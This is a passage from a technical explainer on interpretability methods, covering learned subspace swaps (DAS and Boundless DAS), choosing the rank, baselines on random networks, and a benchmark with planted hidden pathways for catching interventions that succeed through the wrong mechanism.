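The last choice removes the spurious effect because the swap covers the first two hidden values completely. DAS would avoid that choice because the output is no longer the predicted 5. DAS would also avoid (0, 0, 1), the direction that carries the signal in ordinary runs, because the output would overshoot. The choice that keeps the perfect score is (1, −1, −1)/√3, a direction along which the two runs don't differ.

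There are many such directions in practice. With 400 training pairs in a 2,048-dimensional state, as in *CausalGym*'s one-billion-parameter model, d and the differences between the runs span at most 401 dimensions. That leaves at least 1,647 orthogonal directions that could be added to the swap without changing anything on the training pairs. The best training score therefore cannot fall as the rank rises from 1 to 1,648, and a high-rank solution may contain hundreds of dimensions that have no effect on the training pairs. If new pairs differ along those dimensions, the swap disturbs them.

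### How many numbers training can adjust

Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional state means setting k(D − k) free numbers. For D = 4,096, this gives 4,095 numbers at rank one, 32,704 at rank eight and about 1.8 million at rank 512. The count peaks at roughly 4.2 million when k is half of D, then falls to zero when k equals D. Whole-state patching therefore moves the most information but leaves nothing for training to fit.

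Swapping a subspace can also resemble whole-state patching more closely than its rank suggests. If the subspace contains the difference between the base and source states for every pair tested, the two interventions are identical on those pairs. This can happen at a fairly small rank when researchers build all their sentences from a few templates. In that case, a high IIA shows only that the information is somewhere in the state.

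The number of free parameters does not fully measure an intervention's flexibility. The map of two coordinates that produced the parasite features exchanges only one number, yet it can move the state much further than any rank-k swap of the kind described here. A rank-k swap always lands on the sphere whose diameter joins the two states, so it can move the base state at right angles to their difference by at most half the length of that difference, whatever the rank.

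### Learning the number of dimensions

Ordinary DAS requires the researcher to set k before training. For a state with 1,024 dimensions, a complete search would require training a separate subspace for every k from 1 to 1,024, at every site. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS to replace this search with a single training run.

Boundless DAS rotates the entire state and swaps the rotated coordinates up to a movable boundary b. At first the boundary is soft. Rotated coordinate i takes a share of roughly

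1 / (1 + e^((i − b)/β))

of its new value from the source run and the rest from the base run, where β sets the width of the transition. With b = 100 and β = 50, coordinate 50 takes 73% of its value from the source and coordinate 150 takes 27%. Since these shares change smoothly with b, gradient descent can move the boundary while it trains the rotation. The researcher gradually reduces β until each coordinate comes almost entirely from one run, then rounds the shares to 0 or 1 for testing.

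This takes fewer training runs, but each run is larger. For a 4,096-dimensional state, the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, compared with 4,096 for a single direction. Testing several hypotheses at many layers and tokens still takes many runs.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters, which was asked whether a price lay between two limits. They compared four accounts of how it might do this. In one, the model separately checks whether the price is above the lower limit. In another, it also separately checks whether the price is below the upper limit. These two accounts had the most support, with IIAs of 0.90 and 0.86 at their best sites. An account based on the midpoint of the range reached 0.70, and one in which the model represents the range as a single variable reached 0.72. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions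 correctly.

The successful alignments also worked when the prompts changed. A subspace trained on one price range still had an IIA of 0.95 on another, and changing the answers from yes and no to true and false lowered the best IIA by only about one to three points. These results are better evidence than a high score on the original prompt alone.

In successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the state, or about 200 to 400 dimensions. Each variable has only two values, which a single line can hold if the line is the same for every input. The subspace may be larger because the line differs between inputs or because some dimensions do nothing. The learned width doesn't distinguish these explanations, so it doesn't directly measure how many dimensions the model needs.

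The method can also fail with a very large subspace. Dalton used it to search for carries in Olmo-3-7B, without success. The learned subspaces had 2,137 dimensions in the early post-training checkpoint and 2,102 in the final one, just over half of the 4,096 available. Swapping them produced the exact predicted answer on only 1.6% of held-out pairs in the early checkpoint and 12.5% in the final one.

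The digits that should have stayed the same did so in 62.5% of cases in the early checkpoint and 90.3% in the final one. The early checkpoint's swap therefore disturbed other digits far more often than it produced the intended change. Dalton trained on 1,024 pairs, or about one pair for every 4,000 free parameters in a subspace of this size. A subspace with enough dimensions to contain a carry can still miss it if training doesn't find the right dimensions or if the carry isn't represented at the chosen site.

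### Comparing learned subspaces with other choices

Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing what to swap in their MIB benchmark. DAS trained a new set of directions. One method divided the state into principal components and another into sparse autoencoder features, and training then selected which of these to swap. A fourth method selected which of the state's original coordinates to swap, and whole-state patching swapped the entire state.

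One of their tasks was a multiple-choice question about an object's colour. They hypothesised that the model first finds the position of the correct answer in the list and then retrieves its letter. To separate these steps, the source question had the answer in a different position and used different letters. If the swap transfers only the position, the model should give the letter in the base question's list at the position of the source question's answer. The following IIAs are percentages for Gemma-2, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

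| What the method selects | Answer letter | Answer position | City's continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 75 (85) |
| Original coordinates | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 66 (71) |
| Principal components | 57 (96) | 52 (81) | 63 (70) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 64 (72) |
| Whole state | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 48 (62) |

Whole-state patching transferred the answer letter perfectly at its best layer, where presumably little else in the state affected the output. It transferred the answer's position less reliably because it could also carry over the letter.

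The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, since the methods differ in which directions they can use as well as in how many they swap. DAS also has an advantage because it trains its directions on the desired outcome, while the other methods only select from existing ones. Mueller and colleagues report that DAS did best overall, though not in every test. When the methods were used to find the carry in addition in Gemma-2, selecting coordinates reached 43% and DAS 35%, but Mueller and colleagues consider all the Gemma-2 results on this task to be at chance. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than the original coordinates.

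### Three subspaces for one pronoun

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult it can be to interpret several successful subspaces together. Its test sentences first refer to a technician as *they*, then mention a customer as *she*, and finally leave a gap for the technician's pronoun. A model might reuse the technician's pronoun, repeat the most recent one, or follow a stereotype and output *he*.

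When Boundless DAS was used to look for each mechanism in six models, the best IIAs ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 for remembering the pronoun, from 0.64 to 1.00 for repeating the most recent one, and from 0.60 to 0.90 for the stereotype. Taken separately, these results suggest that each mechanism has its own subspace.

Trinley and colleagues tested each learned subspace on the data designed for the others and found that two of them behaved alike. In Qwen2.5-7B, the memory and stereotype subspaces scored 0.94 and 0.81 on one dataset but 0.32 and 0.39 on another, where the recency subspace scored 0.90. The researchers conclude that memory and stereotype overlap while recency is distinct. Subspaces that are large enough must overlap to some extent. For example, two subspaces of 2,137 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional state share at least 178 dimensions.

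A high IIA also didn't mean that a mechanism was needed to explain ordinary predictions. In OLMo-2-7B, the mechanism for remembering the pronoun had the highest IIA of the three, 0.94. But when Trinley and colleagues predicted the model's pronoun probabilities from a weighted combination of the mechanisms, the predictions had a similarity of 0.961 to the actual probabilities whether or not the combination included the memory mechanism.

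The stereotype results for OLMo-2-1B need particular care because the study lists *he* as this model's stereotypical pronoun for every occupation. The stereotype variable therefore never changes, and a swap that pushed every answer towards *he* would count as a success.

### When the map can fit anything

Rank-k swaps still assume that the model represents a variable in a linear subspace. A researcher can drop this assumption by applying an invertible non-linear map φ to the state. The swap then replaces some coordinates of φ(h_b) with the corresponding coordinates of φ(h_s), and the inverse of φ turns the result back into a state the model can process.

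*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, if φ is unrestricted, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm under a few conditions. The inputs must be countable, as text is. Different inputs must produce different states at every layer, and every output must be reachable from some state. The algorithm's steps must fit the order of the network's layers, and the network must solve the task.

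The result is easier to understand if φ acts as a lookup table. After the swap, the coordinates combine one run's value for the supposed variable with everything else from another run. Usually no ordinary input produces this combination, so φ can map it to any state for which the network gives the desired output. A linear map doesn't allow this choice, because its values on enough states determine its values everywhere.

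An existence theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map, so the study also trained reversible neural networks to serve as φ. In Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, it tested a variable recording the order of two names. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on held-out examples even in models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with trained versions of the two smallest models, which cannot do the task.

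In the experiments with Pythia-410m, the result depended on how flexible the map was. The model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly from the start. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose along with the model's performance on the task. The eight-layer map's success is therefore almost no evidence of what the model has learned.

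More flexible maps also erased differences between layers. In a small network that judged whether two equality relations matched, swaps made with linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, while those made with non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all three. The study calls this a dilemma, because linear maps may miss a variable that is there, but there is no agreed limit on how flexible a non-linear map should be.

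### What random networks reveal

Researchers can estimate this flexibility by running the same search on a network with random weights. Geiger and colleagues' first DAS paper included such a check on BERT, an early language model. A 256-dimensional swap scored 0.95 in the trained model and 0.39 in a random one, so swapping hundreds of dimensions doesn't necessarily make every hypothesis succeed.

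Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a randomly initialised model with the same architecture as Alpaca. The IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, while always giving the most common answer would score 66%. Swapping the learned subspace mostly made the model favour *yes* or *no* without distinguishing between them. Another search could make the model favour the arbitrary words *dog* and *give*. The IIA fell to 0% when the researchers changed the prompts in the same way they had for Alpaca, or moved the subspace to a model with different random weights.

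A simpler control keeps the trained model but replaces the learned rotation with a random one. At one site in Alpaca, this reduced IIA from 0.83 to 0.53. This control tests whether training the rotation mattered, while a random network tests whether the search for a rotation depends on anything the model has learned.

Testing on a random network can expose a map that succeeds on any network, but a low score there is not sufficient evidence for a feature. A trained model has many real directions that a search can combine, such as gender and grammatical number, and a random model may have nothing comparable. A search could therefore score low on the random model and still find a parasite feature in the trained one.

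### Choosing a rank

The main trade-offs look like this for a state with 4,096 dimensions:

| What is swapped | Dimensions preserved | Values it can always hold exactly | Free numbers | Choosing the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 4,095 | 2 | 4,095 | fixed |
| 8 dimensions | 4,088 | 9 | 32,704 | one run per rank tried |
| 2,048 dimensions | 2,048 | 2,049 | 4.2 million | a sweep or Boundless DAS |
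| Whole state | 0 | any number | 0 | no training |
| Coordinates of a non-linear map | no fixed number | depends on the map | depends on the map | map and size both need choosing |

A reasonable way to choose k is to train at ranks such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64, with several random starts at each. The rank should be chosen on one set of held-out pairs and the score reported on another, because picking the best of many runs inflates the result. The held-out pairs should contain new words or entities, and some should test answers that the swap should not change. The smallest rank whose score is within the noise of the best is usually the sensible choice. Repeating the sweep on a random network shows how much of the improvement comes from having more parameters to fit.

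The researcher can then take the best single direction, d₁, and train a second direction, d₂, at right angles to it. After each training step, the procedure subtracts d₂'s component along d₁ and rescales the result to length one. The swap exchanges only d₂ during this training, unlike Tanyel and Ayvaz's test, which swaps all the dimensions except one.

If all pairs share one output direction and d₁ lies between the average change and the gradient, the first-order theory predicts that d₂ cannot have a positive mean effect. In the two-coordinate example, the only direction left after the best one has an effect of −0.207. So if a second direction works on held-out pairs, d₁ is not a complete explanation. If d₂ succeeds mainly where d₁ fails, the feature probably needs more than one dimension, as the twenty names do. If both succeed on the same pairs, the model may hold two copies of the information,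 or one of the swaps may work through a path the model doesn't normally use.

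## Which tests tell a direction the model uses from one that only changes the output?

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) alone can't distinguish a second copy of a feature from a path the model doesn't normally use. Several other tests can help, but each rules out only one kind of false success.

### New words, templates and answer labels

Training may have fitted the direction to particular words or sentence templates. A researcher can check this by freezing the direction and swapping along it on pairs not used in training.

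Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, trained subspaces in Gemma-2 to hold the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question with lettered options, then tested them with different labels. When both runs used lowercase letters, every learned subspace still transferred the position in 100% of cases. When the source question used digits and the base question used the original letters, the swap worked on 92–96% of pairs. When the source used the original letters and the base used digits, it worked on only 45–49%, although the model answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the subspace holds the position whatever the source's labels are, but that the model doesn't rely on it alone when the labels are digits. Testing on held-out questions with the original labels would not have revealed this.

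In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used prompts that give an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief or the past, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They trained an eight-dimensional subspace to control which colour the model names for one kind of context, then used it unchanged on the others. In three models of about three billion parameters, the swap produced the intended colour in 79–92% of cases, compared with 28–38% for random subspaces of the same size. The result is more convincing because they decided beforehand how much transfer would count as a shared mechanism. But every context used the same four colours, so the subspace might represent the context being asked about or just the colour the model is about to name.

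Even if a swap works on new inputs, the model may not use the direction. For example, the swap that made a review's topic control its sentiment also worked on unseen words.

### A second behaviour that depends on the same variable

If a direction holds an object's colour, swapping it should also change whatever the model infers from that colour. Steele and colleagues tested this with a sorting rule: blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones go to Ben. Without a swap, Qwen2.5-3B applied the rule perfectly. Swapping a subspace trained to change the colour the model named changed that colour in 100% of cases but never changed the recipient. Swapping another subspace, trained on the recipient, changed the recipient in 100% of cases and the named colour in 32%.

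They conclude that the model uses different subspaces to report a colour and to reason with it. A simpler possibility is that the first subspace affects only the choice of word. Either way, it would be wrong to call that subspace the model's record of the colour. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the subspace trained on the named colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

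Even if both behaviours change, the direction may still be spurious. In the made-up example of a parasite feature, the swap took its value from gender but turned the state for "The man" into the state for "The women". Every behaviour that depends on grammatical number would then change as expected. The test shows that the swap affects a variable the model uses, but not that the swapped value came from that variable.

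### Random directions as a baseline

A learned direction may score well in a swap because almost any direction would. In one run on Qwen2.5-3B, swapping a learned direction gave the intended colour in 88.3% of held-out cases, while a random direction and the difference of means each scored 58.3%. The evidence for the learned direction is therefore its margin of 30 percentage points over the other two.

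The baseline may be high because the model already gave many of the intended answers without a swap. Reporting its score with no intervention would have shown whether it did. Steele and colleagues instead attribute the high baseline to the source's colour leaking through any direction, but an ordinary swap along a random direction in a 2,048-dimensional state typically moves the state only about 2% as far as whole-state patching does.

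One random direction is not enough for a comparison, because the effect varies widely between draws. In a related steering test, three random draws at the same layer changed the answer in 2% to 57% of cases. Over 20 draws, the range was 16% to 58%, with a mean of 40%. The steering vector under test reached 48%, so a researcher could have reported a large effect or none, depending on which random direction they compared it with. With B random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which occurs when the learned direction beats all of them. For B = 20 this is 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

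The baseline also varies between tasks. On the MIB benchmark, Muratore and Mathis found that random subspaces averaged 33% for the position of the right answer and 26% for the carry in addition. DAS averaged 31% for the carry in Gemma-2, only five points above the random average.

Random directions are a weak baseline. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction will almost never line up with anything the model computes, so nearly every successful search will beat it. A harder baseline is to run the same search for something the model shouldn't represent, such as *CausalGym*'s arbitrary words or the rule that ties the verb to the subject's gender.

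### Untrained networks as a baseline

The search for a direction may be flexible enough to succeed on any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. In the paper's equivalent, a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the states of a BERT model with random weights.

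For a learned swap, the corresponding test is to repeat the whole search on a network with random weights, as Wu and colleagues did for Alpaca. A researcher can also use a checkpoint from early in training, or randomise a single block to test whether the result depends on what that block learned. Some of these controls need only a forward pass for methods that don't train anything, but DAS needs a new training run for each so that the search has the same chance to succeed.

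*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the random-network test a low bar. This is true for learned swaps, because a search that fails on a random network can still find a direction in the trained one that changes the output but that the model doesn't normally use. The test also can't distinguish between incompatible hypotheses with equally high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and collecting more pairs of the same kind only makes their scores more precise.

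### Comparing the swap with the whole state

None of these controls measures how much of the effect the model itself produces at the site. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check in three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. Patch the site both alone and together with one other region of the sentence, and use whichever setting gives the site the larger effect on the training pairs.
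2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above one, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

In every case, the learned swap is also repeated with later attention weights frozen at their values from the base run. The tests take at most five patched forward passes per test pair, and the direction can come from any method.

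The examples come from Qwen2.5-0.5B. Every row except the last uses the earlier film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and the last uses a sentence that ends "and I felt very". Effects are in units of T.

| Site | Learned swap | Whole state | Ratio (95% interval) | Learned swap, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 (0.90–1.04) | 0.44 |
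| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.102 | 8.5 (7.8–9.3) | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 (2.91–3.05) | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | at most 0.0004 | none | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | at most 0.042 | none | 0.43 |

At "cherished", whole-state patching gives 0.102 T (interval 0.093 to 0.110), so the site passes on about a tenth of the total effect. The learned swap exceeds this by about 0.76 T. Freezing attention removes 89% of the learned effect and leaves 0.09 T, close to the whole-state result. The model therefore probably uses this site a little, and the swap probably gets most of its effect by making later layers attend to the word more than they normally would.

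The last row shows why freezing attention can't replace the comparison with whole-state patching. Whole-state patching has no reliable effect in that row, yet the learned swap keeps most of its effect when attention is frozen. The swap is at the last word, where the model produces its answer, so attention doesn't need to carry the change to another word.

A ratio near one shows only that the size of the effect is plausible. The disputed direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network has a ratio near one, and so does any direction trained to match the whole-state effect. A ratio below one isn't evidence against a direction, because the reference swap may include a second region that the learned swap didn't change.

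The comparison also requires pairs for which replacing the whole state should give the output that the hypothesis predicts, such as two sentences that differ only in the subject's number. Pairs that also differ in attributes meant to stay fixed, such as the city pairs in RAVEL, are unsuitable. Replacing the whole state changes those attributes too, so a learned subspace may score higher simply because it isolates the variable. To measure how far the subspace's effect exceeds the whole state's, a researcher needs a second set of pairs that differ only in the variable.

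### When leaving the natural states matters

A swap can combine values that never occur together, so the model's response may be poor evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. Grant and colleagues distinguish between harmless and pernicious departures from natural states.

A swap can produce a state that the model would never produce by itself, but this is harmless for many claims if later computation ignores the difference. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, and the swap changes its value from 3 to 1. The value 1 may never have occurred with the rest of the base state, but the model behaves as it would have with 3. The swap is still good evidence that the sign matters.

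A pernicious departure activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. The output may still match the prediction. In their three-unit network, adding the average difference between classes gave the right answer, but through a normally inactive unit. The harm can also go unnoticed if the intervention is tested in only some contexts. In an extended version of this network, the same edit gives class A when a separate context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Without the edit, the context value would have to exceed 1.25 to produce class C.

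Whether a departure from the model's normal activity is a problem depends on the claim. Activating a normally silent unit may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally produces that output.

To keep swaps closer to natural states, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS loss. Suppose the base subject is singular and animate, the source subject is plural and inanimate, and the swap should transfer only the number. The researcher averages the states of natural inputs with plural, animate subjects to get a target c. If h is the state after the swap, the extra loss is

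½|h − c|² − ½ cos(h, c)

which falls as h gets closer to c in position and direction. A weight ε sets its importance relative to the ordinary DAS loss. On the price-range task in a seven-billion-parameter model, small values of ε made the swapped states more natural without lowering the IIA.

They also tried a version that compares only the learned subspaces and needs no behavioural loss. In a synthetic task with ten classes, it cut the distance between swapped and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was above 0.99 in both cases. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes absent from training.

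The method needs natural examples of the intended combination, so it has no target for a city in both France and Asia. It also reduces every departure from natural states, including harmless ones. The researchers say that staying closer to natural states doesn't rule out an active hidden path, and that they have no general way to tell which departures are harmful.

### A benchmark with planted pathways

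Ordinary models provide no ground truth for testing such a detector, because nobody knows which successes used the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created ground truth by adding hidden pathways to four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing *he* or *she* after openings such as "The king from Paris said that".

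Each planted unit measures the input to a later MLP along some direction and activates only above a threshold, which is just above the highest value that any benchmark prompt reaches. If the prompts reach at most 4.0, for example, the threshold might be 4.2. Without an intervention, the unit stays inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the model's answers stay the same. But if an intervention pushes the value to 5.2, the unit activates and can change the answer.

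The true label comes from running each intervention twice, once with the planted pathways on and once with them off. An intervention that gives the intended answer only with the pathways on is a wrong-mechanism success. This label is exact for the planted pathways, but an intervention that also succeeds with them off could still depend on an unknown pathway that was not planted.

There were four kinds of planted pathway. The first consists of new units that are normally inactive. The second sends extra input to a single existing neuron, and the third spreads that input over 64 neurons. The fourth spreads it over 128 neurons but keeps each neuron's value within its range on natural prompts, so only the combination of values is unusual.

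They scored each detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random wrong-mechanism success higher than a random other success, counting ties as half. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes score 3 and 1, and two other successes score 2 and 0. The wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank the two kinds of success the wrong way round.

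The obvious detector measures how far the modified state is from natural states at the site. Its AUROC was only 0.21 to 0.46 on the gender task and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Successes through planted pathways often produced states closer to natural ones than other successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Reversing the detector's scores wouldn't fix the problem, because the direction of the error varied between models and tasks.

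Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, uses the MLP neurons in the layers after the site. For each answer, they record each neuron's activation range at the last position on natural prompts, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping each neuron to its range for the answer the modified run gave. The score is how much clamping lowers the log odds of that answer, divided by the typical log odds on natural prompts. For example, if clamping changes the log odds from 3 to −1 and the typical value is 2.5, the score is 4/2.5 = 1.6.

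A variant first replaces the later activity with the nearest match built from similar natural runs. This replacement can remove unusual combinations as well as unusual values. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two tasks.

| Planted pathway | Distance at the site | Clamping | Match to natural runs, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent units | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
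| One existing neuron | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons within their ranges | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The results in the first three rows are less impressive than they look, because clamping a silent unit switches it off, which is nearly the same operation that defines the true label. Liu and Chen treat those rows as a sanity check and the last row as the informative one. In the last row, plain clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. The variant raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases but was no better than chance on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B.

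The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware lowered the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and the AUROC of clamping from 0.86 to 0.76. The averages over many configurations are more reliable.

### Trained directions seek out the planted pathways

The benchmark also shows how often DAS finds a direction that relies on an available shortcut. On the gender task, Liu and Chen trained directions in models with the first three kinds of planted pathway. The pathways supplied more than half of the margin in favour of the answer in 81–100% of the successes. On agreement, where the model's own signal is stronger, they did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Pathways that kept neurons within their ranges supplied more than half of the margin in fewer successes, 6–25% on the gender task.

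They also ran a restricted search that excluded the main directions along which natural states vary and the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. In GPT-2 on the gender task, this search still succeeded in 12–26% of cases with the first three kinds of pathway, always mainly through the planted units.

A penalty on unusual later activity helped the ordinary search in GPT-2. The share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But in the restricted search, at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the planted pathways. A penalty of this kind therefore doesn't make successes trustworthy when training can't reach the real feature.

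Liu and Chen built the shortcuts to be strong, so these shares describe what training does when strong shortcuts exist. They don't measure how common such paths are in ordinary models.

### What the detector found in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then ran the clamping test on the original models, counting a success as suspicious if it scored above 1. For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task. Even the restricted search produced few or no suspicious successes in GPT-2 and Pythia. In Pythia-6.9B, excluding only one main direction and the DAS direction still left 2,232 successes. None was suspicious, probably because the real feature extends beyond the excluded directions.

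Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On agreement, 49 of 154 restricted successes were suspicious with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded (about 30% each). All came from swaps at the last token after layer 20, and they involved normally active neurons outside their usual ranges, not silent neurons. Liu and Chen call them candidates because an unmodified model has no known correct answers to check them against, and because the clamping itself can affect later layers.

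A clean result also doesn't rule out a wrong mechanism. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three kinds but at most 2.6% for the fourth. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last position, so it misses paths that run through attention. This may help explain why it found so little, while Tanyel and Ayvaz found thousands of sites where only the learned swap had an effect. Most of those effects were too small to change an answer, and most of their total passed through attention. The two results are therefore compatible, and the clamping test can't replace the comparison with the whole state.

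### An order for running the tests

The cheap tests should come first, especially those that can show that a site isn't worth searching.

1. Fix the predicted outputs and the pass marks before training. Prepare one set of pairs that differ only in the variable and another that also varies the attributes meant to stay fixed. Set aside new words, templates and answer labels.
2. Patch the whole state at every candidate site, using the first set of pairs. This needs no training. If a site has no reliable effect, a learned success there is not evidence that the model uses it.
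3. Train the direction from several random starts. Score it on the held-out pairs alongside no intervention and at least 20 random directions.
4. Compare the learned effect with the whole-state effect, then repeat it with attention frozen. If freezing removes most of the excess, report the whole-state effect as the site's contribution.
5. Check that the swap changes a second behaviour that depends on the variable and leaves the other attributes alone.
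6. Repeat the search for a rule the model doesn't follow and on a network with random weights. If the false rule works about as well as the real one, the original score can't support the hypothesis. The null-space split, a chart of the plane or deleting the direction may then help to show why.
7. Clamp later neurons to their natural ranges. Plant a few pathways in a copy of the model first and check that the test finds them, because a clean result means little if it can't.
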